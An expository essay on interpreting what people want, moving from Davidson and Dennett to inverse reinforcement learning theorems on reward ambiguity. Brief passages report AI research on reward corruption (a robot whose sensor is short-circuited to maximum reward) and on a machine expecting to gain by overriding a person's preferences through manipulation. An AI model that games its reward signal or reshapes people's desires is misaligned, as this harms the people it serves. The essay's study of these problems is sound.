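Davidson accepted Quine's thesis of indeterminacy and thought it almost trivial. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that temperature isn't real. He thought that we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures, and that more than one set of sentences can do this. *A Defense of Derangement* quotes a passage in which he applied this to preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13.

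The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 15, minus 32. Both sets put the options in the same order and place the middle one halfway between the others. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, reports that for Davidson, the fact of the matter is whatever stays the same under such changes. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, therefore rejected doubts about whether there are facts about what people believe and want.

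Dennett thought the comparison was wrong for Brown and Jones because they make different bets. Using Fahrenheit instead of Celsius never leads people to expect different weather, and a formula converts each scale into the other, but no formula converts the prediction that Ella will kill herself into the prediction that she won't. He concluded that Davidson had overlooked the possibility that two conflicting patterns could fit the same data.

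If Brown and Jones both adopt the 50 per cent forecasts, that reason no longer applies, but their readings can still differ by more than a choice of scale. Suppose Ella orders steak half the time and lobster the other half. Brown thinks she wants lobster and orders steak out of habit, while Jones thinks she wants steak and orders lobster to impress people. A host who wants to please her would serve lobster if he believed Brown and steak if he believed Jones. He would choose the same dish with either of Davidson's two sets of numbers. Different readings are as harmless as different temperature scales only if they lead people to treat the person in the same way, as well as to expect the same behaviour.

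The host's problem comes from not knowing which of Ella's orders made sense by her own standards. *Measuring the Mental*, an article about the comparison with measurement, likewise concludes that the indeterminacy of meaning depends largely on an indeterminacy of rationality.

### Looking inside the head

Jerry Fodor would have told the host to look for the answer in Ella's brain. As Dennett describes his view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in behaviour also exists, more clearly, in the brain, as sentences in a language of thought. This clean inner process, together with lapses and other interference, would produce Ella's behaviour, just as a program that first drew perfect bars produced the noisy frames. Anyone who read the program could see the bars exactly. On this view, Brown and Jones disagree about something inside Ella's head, and at most one of them is right.

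Dennett answered with frames he had made in the opposite way. He scattered black dots most densely around five positions and gradually more thinly on either side, which gave blurred bars without edges. Then he repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the frame and made the dots inside it match the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although he had not started with any. He suggested that beliefs may get their sharp edges from language in a similar way. When a customer in *True Believers* asks for some baked beans, the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" A customer who had to answer would end up with a more exact desire than he had before.

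The frames show that clean patterns can come from an untidy process, but they don't show how the brain works. Dennett treated that as an open empirical question, and he said the stability of a tie like Ella's depended on Fodor's being wrong. Ten years earlier, he had expected some loose version of the language of thought to be correct. His best reason was that the brain copes with an enormous range of situations using limited machinery, and nobody had described another way to do this in any detail. But he noted that every model proposed so far had become unmanageably complex. If his expectation was right, how much trouble it makes for Ella's tie depends on how loose the correct version is.

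Finding a sentence in Ella's brain would not settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones, because someone would still have to work out what it meant. Dennett held that an inner state represents something only through its role in controlling behaviour. If he is right, Brown and Jones could each assign the state a meaning that suited his own account of her behaviour, and they would still disagree. Fodor needs a way to fix the meaning without first deciding which of Ella's actions were mistakes.

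Engel argued against Dennett that if talk of beliefs predicts people well, and not by coincidence, there should be some regular connection between beliefs and what happens in the brain. He thought that admitting such a connection would bring Dennett close to Fodor, or to Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. Dennett can say that the connection is only statistical, with many small processes adding up to roughly rational behaviour. That explains why predictions usually succeed, but not which brain processes would count for or against attributing a particular belief.

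The philosopher Rawling distinguishes the claim that behaviour fits several interpretations from the claim that nothing beyond behaviour makes one of them true. The story of Brown and Jones illustrates the first claim and assumes the second. Ludwig, in a criticism of Davidson, gives a reason to doubt the second claim without assuming a language of thought. We apparently apply words like "believe" and "want" to ourselves without interpreting our own behaviour. If so, these words do more than summarise behaviour, and it is a real question which of two equally predictive accounts is correct. Ella's own view of what she wants might then be better evidence than a third party's observations, though people can be wrong about themselves.

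Byrne gives an example of a belief that never shows in behaviour. A man out walking alone sees a rabbit in long grass, thinks "Lo, a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it, and forgets it before he gets home. He certainly believed that there was a rabbit, but an interpreter who watched a film of the whole walk, or even of his whole life, would have no grounds for attributing the belief to him. Byrne points out that the man would have mentioned the rabbit if he had met a hunter soon afterwards. His policy would include this fact, which even a complete record of what he did leaves out, because a policy also covers the situations he never met.

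## A policy split into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows from the start a person's whole policy and how each action changes the world. Brown and Jones could hope that more of Ella's behaviour would settle their disagreement, but this observer can already predict every choice, so she would learn nothing by watching longer. If she still can't tell what the person wants, the reason isn't a lack of data.

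Two better-known difficulties in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. The scale of a reward function is arbitrary, but this is as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Behaviour in one environment may also fail to reveal a preference, but an observer can then watch the person in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann considered people who make mistakes of an unknown kind. Watching such a person in more environments may not help, because the mistakes carry over from one environment to the next.

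### Every reward function fits

Their first theorem has a one-line proof. Take any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, and let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so $R$ fits the behaviour perfectly. Conversely, if a planner can produce $\pi$, some reward function makes it do so. Fitting the behaviour therefore doesn't restrict the reward function, and it rules out only planners that cannot produce $\pi$.

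Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

An observer needs some reason beyond the behaviour itself to exclude a planner that ignores its input, even though such a thing hardly deserves to be called a planner. Most of the paper is about whether a general preference for simple explanations could be that reason.

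### Five accounts of one smoker

A small version of the smoker makes the rival accounts easy to write down. The smoker meets three situations and has two possible actions in each:

- In a shop, he can buy cigarettes or walk past. He buys.
- When a friend asks, he can say "I want to quit" or "I'm happy smoking". He says he wants to quit.
- A clinic offers him a binding promise to go without cigarettes from next week. He can sign or refuse, and he signs.

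Each row of the table is a planner-reward pair that produces exactly this policy. The score of what he does comes first, then the score of what he doesn't do.

| Account | Shop: buy / walk past | Friend: "quit" / "happy" | Clinic: sign / refuse | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | does these three things whatever the scores |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | takes the higher score |
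| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | takes the lower score |
| Weak-willed | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | takes the higher score, except in the shop |
| Weak-willed, reversed | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | takes the lower score, except in the shop |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts for any policy, and call them degenerate. On the indifferent account, the smoker wants nothing and acts by rote. On the greedy account, he wants to do exactly what he does in each situation and never makes a mistake. On the anti-greedy account, he dislikes everything he does and always picks the worse option.

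The greedy recipe also works for people who don't always do the same thing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers both commonly use a "softmax" rule, which in its simplest form makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. An observer can reproduce any set of probabilities with this rule by scoring each action by the logarithm of its own probability. Suppose the smoker buys on nine evenings out of ten and cares only about the present moment. The scores are then about −0.11 for buying and −2.30 for walking past, and the rule returns exactly 90 and 10 per cent.

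The weak-willed account is the kind that people actually give: he wants to quit, and in the shop he gives in. To reverse it, we put a minus sign in front of both halves. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, which gives

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

In the reversed account, the smoker wants to go on smoking. He acts against this wish at the clinic and with his friend, and acts on it only in the shop. Every planner-reward pair can be reversed in this way, so for any account of a person there is another that fits the same behaviour but assigns the opposite desires.

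### What a machine could lose

Suppose a machine makes all three decisions for the smoker. Under the weak-willed account, each choice in favour of quitting scores 1 and each choice in favour of smoking scores −1, so the total can range from −3 to 3. The reversed account flips these scores, so choices that total $T$ under the weak-willed account total $-T$ under the reversed one. The machine therefore falls short of the best total by $3 - T$ if the weak-willed account is true, and by $3 + T$ if the reversed one is. These shortfalls add up to 6, so at least one of them is 3 or more, which is half of the greatest possible regret.

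A machine that tosses a coin each time has an expected loss of 3 whichever account is right. One that acts on the weak-willed account loses nothing if that account is right and 6 if the reversal is right.

The general proof uses the same pairing. The smoker's behaviour is identical under both accounts, so the machine has nothing to go on and must act identically under both. For any policy $\pi'$ that the machine might follow, there is some reward function $R$ with

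$$\text{Reg}(\pi', R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'',\, R''} \text{Reg}(\pi'', R'').$$

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this first, for a different problem, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They considered machines whose reward signals may be wrong, such as a household robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor. If nothing limits the possible faults, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reading it gets for baking cakes is wrong. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a proportional version, in which every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some candidate reward function if the set of candidates is broad enough.

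A referee for the conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already published the bound, and advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity instead. That seems right. Everitt and colleagues thought the bound unsurprising, because allowing every kind of fault breaks any connection between the signal and the true reward. Allowing every kind of planner likewise breaks the connection between behaviour and desire.

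### Occam's razor

Learning theory has many theorems of this kind, called No Free Lunch theorems. Researchers usually get around them by giving simpler hypotheses more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million 9s has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die will almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of digits.

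The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore fix a small number of bits, $c$, and call a language reasonable if a few basic manipulations add no more than $c$ bits to a program. These include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, and negating a planner and a reward function. They also include turning a policy into a planner that always returns it, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise. Each would take a line or two in an ordinary programming language.

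With these definitions, they proved two propositions.

**Proposition 7: the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the policy.** The simplest pair that fits the policy has a program $K$ bits long. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a short extra step, at most $c$ bits long, turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So each of them has a program of at most $K + c$ bits.

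By Proposition 8, the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because adding or removing the minus signs takes at most $c$ bits.

How much this shows depends on the size of $c$. Under the standard simplicity weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that is 20 bits simpler is favoured by about a million to one. The referee objected to an earlier draft because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with $c$. Proposition 7 places the degenerate pairs among the simplest, but doesn't prove that an observer would choose one.

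Proposition 8 is harder to get around. An account and its reversal may differ in length by a few bits, but which is shorter probably depends on whether the language makes "prefer the higher number" or "prefer the lower number" easier to write. Observing the smoker can't change this difference, because both accounts predict everything he does.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalising running time would not rule out the indifferent account, which runs the policy only once. The greedy account seems slower, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find the best one. But Armstrong and Mindermann described a shortcut in which the planner checks whether its reward function merely encodes a policy and, if so, runs that policy directly. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes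 all three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures of them, such as one in which a smoker acts by rote in the shop and greedily everywhere else.

### Is the account we would accept more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that any account people would find acceptable is well above the minimum complexity. They could hardly have proved this, because nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable account, and anyone who had one could simply search for accounts that met it.

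One of their arguments is based on how detailed human error is. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable account has to give the size of this bias for every kind of goods, and do the same for hundreds of other biases, so it must be long. But the policy is long too, and it already includes all those offers for chocolate and wine. The conjecture requires the account to be longer than the shortest description of the policy, and this argument doesn't show that it is.

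Their evidence about disagreement is more relevant. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values also change with the order of the questions. If one policy has many acceptable accounts, choosing one adds information that the policy doesn't contain. Choosing among a thousand accounts takes about 10 bits, and choosing among accounts that differ on 300 separate yes-or-no judgements about what counts as a bias takes 300. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour and haven't found one, though this is only suggestive.

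The referee called the assumption behind this part of the draft strong and unjustified, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. A sceptic can still reasonably answer that people may really have desires and ways of pursuing them, in which case the shortest description of their behaviour might refer to those desires. The acceptable account would then be the simplest, and the degenerate ones, which are built from it, would be only slightly more complex. Proposition 7 is consistent with this.

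The sceptic can add that the argument also threatens physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. We could instead have no initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. A construction like the one used for the degenerate pairs makes this alternative only slightly more complex than the best physical theory, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

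This comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, physicists can test the same laws on many different initial conditions, whereas the observer sees the smoker's planner applied to only one reward function, the smoker's own. Second, a tie between physical theories usually has no practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but engineers can use either and get the same answers. Two accounts of the smoker also make the same predictions, but a machine acting on one will do the opposite of a machine acting on the other.

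Some writers would reject simplicity as a guide even in physics. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It quotes Milton Friedman's view that the choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well "must to some extent be arbitrary".

### Counting planners as if they were keys

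The cipher offers a way to see how much an observer gives away when she allows every planner. Suppose the smoker's reward function only ranks the two actions in each situation. There are then eight possible reward functions and eight possible policies. A planner assigns one of the eight policies to each of the eight reward functions, so there are $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ planners. If we fix any one reward function, exactly $8^7 = 2{,}097{,}152$ of them turn it into the observed policy. An observer who thinks all planners equally likely, whatever the reward function, must therefore calculate

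$$P(\pi \mid R) = \frac{8^7}{8^8} = \frac{1}{8}$$

for every $R$. By Bayes' rule, her probabilities for the eight reward functions are the same after she sees the policy as they were before. With $n$ situations, the result is $2^{-n}$ instead of 1/8, but it is still the same for every reward function. The behaviour tells her nothing about what the smoker wants, just as a ciphertext made with a one-time pad reveals nothing about the message.

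She can restrict the planners instead. If she allows only the greedy planner, one reward function fits. If she also allows the anti-greedy planner, two fit, and they disagree about every situation. This is an exact symmetry, like the swapped letters in the walker's log, so a longer list of situations doesn't remove it.

Suppose she takes the smoker to be rational except for at most one blind spot, a situation in which he always picks the worse action. Four reward functions now fit, one for each possible blind spot and one for no blind spot. With 1,000 situations, 1,001 reward functions fit, but any two of them disagree about at most two situations. If she allows blind spots in up to a tenth of the 1,000 situations, about $10^{140}$ reward functions fit.

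More behaviour doesn't reduce these numbers, because the observer has assumed nothing about what people want. Every pattern of preferences counts as sensible, as if every string of letters were good English. To find a blind spot, she needs redundancy in the reward function. She might assume that someone who prefers health to cigarettes in most situations prefers it in all of them, so that the shop stands out as the exception. She can't get this assumption about desires from the policy.

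### Gibberish is not a decipherment

Dennett has a good reply to most of this. He claimed that two *good* interpretations of a person almost never tie, and the degenerate pairs aren't good. An analyst whose key turns a ciphertext into XQJZV doesn't claim to have found a rival reading. An interpreter who adopts the intentional stance assumes rationality and ordinary desires from the start, so she never considers the possibility that a smoker wants nothing or always chooses what he likes least.

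The greedy account is harder to exclude because it makes the smoker perfectly rational. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong listed "humans are fully rational" among the simplest explanations of human behaviour, along with the theories that they are fully anti-rational or have no preferences. So an assumption of rationality can't rule out the greedy account. The problem is the smoker's supposed desires, which someone has read off the behaviour one at a time, just as someone might say that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett can reject these desires because they aren't on his list of default desires and nothing else explains them.

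The reply shows that degenerate pairs are no evidence against the cryptographer's constraint. But it relies on premises about what people want and how sensible they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They never claimed that interpretation is impossible, and they noticed that people constantly judge one another's desires and mistakes, often in agreement. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they can't have reached this agreement through observation and simplicity alone. People must already share some assumptions, one of which Lewis wrote down as his principle of charity.

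Shannon's analyst also relies on outside knowledge, but she can learn English from unenciphered texts. An interpreter has no comparable source for learning what people want, because everyone else's reward function must also be inferred from behaviour.

Armstrong uses a clickbait filter to illustrate how such premises get into a machine. The filter removes an article, and the programmer says that the article is obviously not clickbait and fixes the "bug". In Armstrong's view, there is no objective bug, and the programmer is putting his own values into the program. This usually works, because people's values are very similar.

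### Two sensible accounts of the smoker

If we grant Dennett's premises, there are at least two candidates for a good reading of the smoker's behaviour. He may be weak-willed, or he may be contented and say he wants to quit only to avoid awkwardness, in which case he signs at the clinic because the nurse is watching. The contented account gives the higher score to whatever he does, so its numbers in the table would be exactly those of the greedy account. A program that rejected every planner-reward pair with that pattern would also reject a sensible description of a person. The contented account is better than the greedy one because it explains all three scores by two familiar desires, for cigarettes and for approval.

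Dennett's shallow facts could distinguish these two accounts. If the smoker would also sign on a website with nobody watching, the account in which the smoker is content needs yet another desire to explain the signing, which makes it less attractive.

The reversed weak-willed account from the table is a different kind of rival to the weak-willed account. In it, the smoker is better off smoking by his own standards, and he judges this correctly in the shop. He makes his mistake when cigarettes are a week away, because he can't then imagine how much he will miss them. So he tells his friend that he wants to quit, and he signs at the clinic or on the website whether or not anyone is watching. Like the weak-willed account, this one attributes one familiar kind of mistake to him, and it predicts the same actions everywhere.

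Reversing *all* of someone's desires gives an absurd result, since the person would also have to want hunger and pain, which Dennett's list of ordinary desires rules out. But reversing only the desires about smoking gives a reading that a thoughtful friend might defend. Counting mistakes doesn't decide between this reading and the weak-willed one. In the table, the smoker makes one mistake on the weak-willed reading and two on the reversed one. But he visits the clinic once and the shop every evening, so counting every occasion favours the reversed reading.

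Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of an action with two sensible but opposite readings. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his betting that he does have them. In this hand, every outcome that is good for her on one reading is bad on the other.

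They acknowledge that in practice we could learn more from other hands, especially one in which Alice knew Bob's cards, though we would already be relying on many normative assumptions. Knowing how Alice thinks might also help, since she probably wants the money if she works out her chances from the cards, and Bob if she works them out from his behaviour. But we would need to know which part of her brain represents the cards. In his talk, Armstrong drew a diagram of an agent with one box for knowledge and another for preferences, both feeding into its choices. Once he had erased the labels, the diagram fitted equally well with the two boxes swapped.

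A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* uses heroin as an example. People who have never tried it refuse it, but if they tried it they would behave as if they wanted more. A machine could conclude that they want heroin and are mistaken to refuse it. Almost everyone would instead trust the earlier, sober judgement. We might not do so for someone who resolves every January never to eat dessert again and is happier each time the resolution fails. An interpreter therefore can't always trust the earlier judgement or always trust the one made at the time, and has to decide whether the smoker's case is more like the heroin or the dessert.

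Perhaps neither judgement is a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people with several aims and no settled way of trading one against another. When forced to choose, they may weigh the aims differently from one occasion to the next, and an observer who assumes they have a single aim will think they are prone to error. The smoker could be like this about health and pleasure. He would then be fully rational, and there would be no answer to what he wants overall.

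A machine that can influence the smoker creates more ties of this sort. Suppose it shows him advertisements and he starts buying twice as many cigarettes. His policy already includes this response to the advertisements. On one account, he is rational throughout and the advertisements gave him new desires; on another, his desires are unchanged and the advertisements interfered with his pursuit of them. Armstrong and Mindermann defined *overriding* someone's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their policy serves that reward function badly. By that definition, the machine has overridden the smoker's reward function only on the second account. They also showed that a machine unsure of someone's reward function may expect to gain by overriding it, if the machine can produce desires that are very easy to satisfy.

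So Dennett's premises rule out the degenerate pairs and the complete reversal, but they leave some ties that matter. The remaining readings have in common that the smoker is a person with ordinary desires, and they include most of the same desires. They differ on which of his choices to respect, which is what the household assistant needs to know.

### Where the missing premise might come from

Later work has mostly looked for ways to supply the premise. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) accepts the Armstrong–Mindermann result and proposes training a program on behaviour whose reward functions are already known. This removes one of the differences from physics, because the training data pair many reward functions with the behaviour each one leads to. The program needs no theory of people's mistakes, and can learn from badly flawed demonstrations or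 from gestures alone. The paper proves that with enough data the program does as well as the evidence allows, provided new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

In a robotics task, the experimenter sets the goal and so knows the reward function. To use the method on smokers, someone would have to collect examples of smokers labelled with what each one really wanted. If the labellers favour the distant judgement, the program will learn to do the same, and the normative assumption will be in the labels instead of the planner.

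Others state the assumption openly and work out what follows. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inferences go wrong. They add that a simple model will almost certainly fail to capture how human preferences relate to behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that a person who is still learning will do about as well in the long run as someone who chose optimally throughout. From that they can recover the person's favourite action in each situation, but generally not how the other actions compare.

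Armstrong hoped that a few explicit assumptions would be enough to start. Psychologists have published a great deal about which human choices are biases, but only as text, and a machine needs some concept of bias before it can use that text. Armstrong guessed that the first 2 per cent of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98 per cent easy. That may be true of anchoring, where nearly everyone agrees that a social security number shouldn't affect what someone will pay for chocolate. Psychologists may be less helpful with the smoker, because two of them could agree on every fact about his cravings and still disagree about whether his mistake is buying cigarettes or going to the clinic.

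## Simulated agents observed in many environments

A programmer who writes a simulated agent chooses both its reward function and its planner. She can therefore check whether an observer has inferred the reward function correctly, which nobody can do for the smoker.

In the easiest case, an agent always takes the best action available and the observer knows this. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that a reward function fits such an agent's behaviour if it satisfies one inequality for each action the agent passes up in each state. The action the agent takes must lead to at least as high a total reward as the one it passes up, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality because all actions then lead to the same total, so further observations can never rule it out.

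### Rebuilding the maze

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside the zero function and asked which other ambiguities an observer could remove by changing the agent's surroundings. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes a shortest path to a square called x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Both accounts predict the same routes.

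The observer can separate them by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, and the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

Amin and Singh also described an observer who can rearrange the states however she likes. To find the agent's favourite state, she runs a knockout tournament, in which she pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One environment holds a whole round, which eliminates half of the candidates. She finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.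 By adjusting the odds until the agent changes its choice, she learns where that state lies between the worst and the best. With 100 states, about two dozen environments are enough to place every state to within a thousandth of that range.

Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only put up walls, because real experimenters can't send an agent straight from one corner of a maze to another. Of the maze's 100 squares, one was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. They measured an observer's error by the square whose value she got most wrong.

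| Method | Mazes observed | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | more than 5 |
| Best method that ignored earlier results | 25 | 0.97 |
| Method that picked each maze to rule out the most | 16 | 0.97 |
| Method that picked each maze to rule out the most | 25 | 0.27 |

The mazes removed most of the ambiguity, and well-chosen mazes removed it faster. But the agent planned perfectly, and the observer knew this and how steeply the agent discounted the future. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up by Amin, Singh and Nan Jiang, also relied on several tasks. It pointed out that the ambiguity remains if a person and a machine merely act together in one environment, even though the person can help resolve the machine's uncertainty.

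### What a noisy agent reveals

An agent that makes occasional mistakes can be easier to interpret than a perfect one. If it always chooses A over B, the observer learns only that it values A more. If it follows the softmax rule and chooses A nine times out of ten, she can calculate that it values A 2.2 points more than B. If it chooses A 99 times out of 100, the difference is 4.6 points. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than perfect ones for this reason. They warned that the advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on unlimited data.

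Even so, observing an agent in one environment isn't enough to determine its reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explained why with a counting argument in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose there are ten states with five possible actions in each, so the reward function consists of 50 scores. The observer learns how often the agent takes each action in each state. The five probabilities in a state add up to one, so only four of them are independent, which gives her 40 independent numbers in total. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state.

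The ten numbers measure how good it is for the agent to be in each state, counting everything it can expect to gain from there. The observer can choose any values for them, and for each choice exactly one reward function produces the behaviour she has seen. So she can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from what it leads to.

### A walk to an orchard

A small example shows what this freedom amounts to. An agent can sit on a bench, which ends the day, or take a path to a gate. At the gate it can enter an orchard or give up, and either choice ends the day. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Here are two readings of what the agent wants:

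| Action | It wants fruit | It likes the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Sit on the bench | 3 | 3 |
| Take the path | 0 | 4 |
| Enter the orchard | 10 | 2 |
| Give up at the gate | 1 | −7 |

Taking the path is worth $0 + 10/2 = 5$ on the first reading and $4 + 2/2 = 5$ on the second, so it beats the bench by 2 points on both. At the gate, entering the orchard beats giving up by 9 points on either reading. A perfect planner will therefore act the same way whichever reading is true, and a softmax agent will make the same mistakes equally often.

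The second reading comes from the first by *potential shaping*. The observer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states where everything ends, and replaces the reward $R$ for getting from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after one step of delay. Here $\gamma$ is 1/2, the gate has $\Phi = 8$, and every other state has zero. Arriving at the gate earns an extra 4 points, and leaving it costs 8. After the halving, the cost cancels the gain.

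Now suppose someone diverts the path to a dead end. An agent that wants fruit would get nothing there, so it sits on the bench for 3 points, but an agent that likes the walk still takes the path because it gets 4 points for doing so.

This prediction depends on the 4 points being a reward for walking. If they are a reward for reaching the gate, the diverted path no longer earns them, and both agents sit on the bench. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this second kind leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, provided the discount stays the same. Changing the discount distinguishes the two readings whichever way the 4 points are earned. If a reward keeps only a fifth of its value after one step, the path is worth 2 points to an agent that wants fruit and 4.4 to one that likes the walk, so only the second agent still takes it.

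Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's policies under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determine its reward function up to an added constant. They tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. A program given only the agent's exact policy at a discount of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but got the rewards wrong. When the program also had the policy for the same rewards at a discount of 0.25, it recovered the rewards from all six random starting points, apart from the constant and a small numerical error.

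It would be hard to observe real people with two different discount rates, because the observer would need two people whom she knew to want the same things and to differ in patience by a known amount. Changing someone's surroundings is easier, but if the new surroundings are too similar to the old, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred rewards.

The second policy also lets her check her assumptions. It supplies another 40 facts, but only nine numbers apart from the constant remain to be found. The other 31 facts are redundant, like the surplus letters of a long ciphertext. If she has assumed the wrong planner, probably no reward function will fit all the facts.

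### Which leftovers matter

Rescaling is harmless for most purposes. Amin and Singh compare a reward function that gives four states 1, 2, 3 and 4 points with one that gives them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A perfect planner behaves identically under both in every environment. The scale would matter if a machine had to add one person's scores to another's.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the agent's behaviour if the agent goes on acting forever, as Amin and Singh assume, but it can if the agent is able to stop. For example, subtracting 10 points from every step of the walk to the orchard makes the bench worth −7 and the path −10, so an agent that used to go for fruit now sits down instead.

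Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if any two reward functions that the data can't separate lead to the same result in the intended use. Most of the kinds of data they studied pass this test when the use is finding the best policy in the environment where the observer collected the data. The test is much harder to pass when the policy is for a new environment.

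Their strongest example involves actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a ferry reaches an island half the time and otherwise drifts into a swamp. The agent's true reward is 10 for the island and 0 for the swamp, which averages 5. A reward of −520 for the island and 530 for the swamp also averages 5, so an agent that cares only about the average behaves identically under both. Then someone improves the ferry so that it reaches the island 60 per cent of the time. The average under the true reward rises to 6, while the average under the other reward falls to −100. Skalse and colleagues proved that this last average could have been any number, and that an observer can face the same problem wherever the chances have changed.

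The proof lets rewards depend on where an action happens to lead, and it sets no limit on their size. If the observer assumes that every score lies between 0 and 10, the average for the improved ferry must lie between 4 and 6. This modest assumption about what the agent wants removes most of the danger, but the observer didn't learn it from the agent's behaviour.

Ambiguity about less attractive options can also do harm in new surroundings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 2026 method generally recovers only the favourite action in each situation, so a machine that relied on it would have no basis for choosing another action when the favourite was unavailable.

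### Beliefs, temptation and desire together

So far, the observer has known the planner. When she doesn't, she also faces the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described. One response is to restrict the possible planners to a short list and infer the planner and the reward function together.

Evans and colleagues did this for the agent that chooses between donuts and a vegetarian café. Their program simulates many agents that differ in how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about which are open, how steeply they discount the future and how noisy their choices are. It gives more weight to the agents that would probably have taken the observed route.

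Evans and colleagues also consider whether the agent foresees its own temptation. They call an agent *naive* if it expects to want the same things later as it does now, and *sophisticated* if it predicts the change. A naive agent that prefers the café takes the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way, and goes in. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

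The program infers from the first route that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, the café must be worth more to it than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out that way. But the café can't be worth much more, or the agent would have walked past the shop. The route therefore rules out many combinations of values and discount rates, but a higher value for the café still fits if the agent also discounts more steeply.

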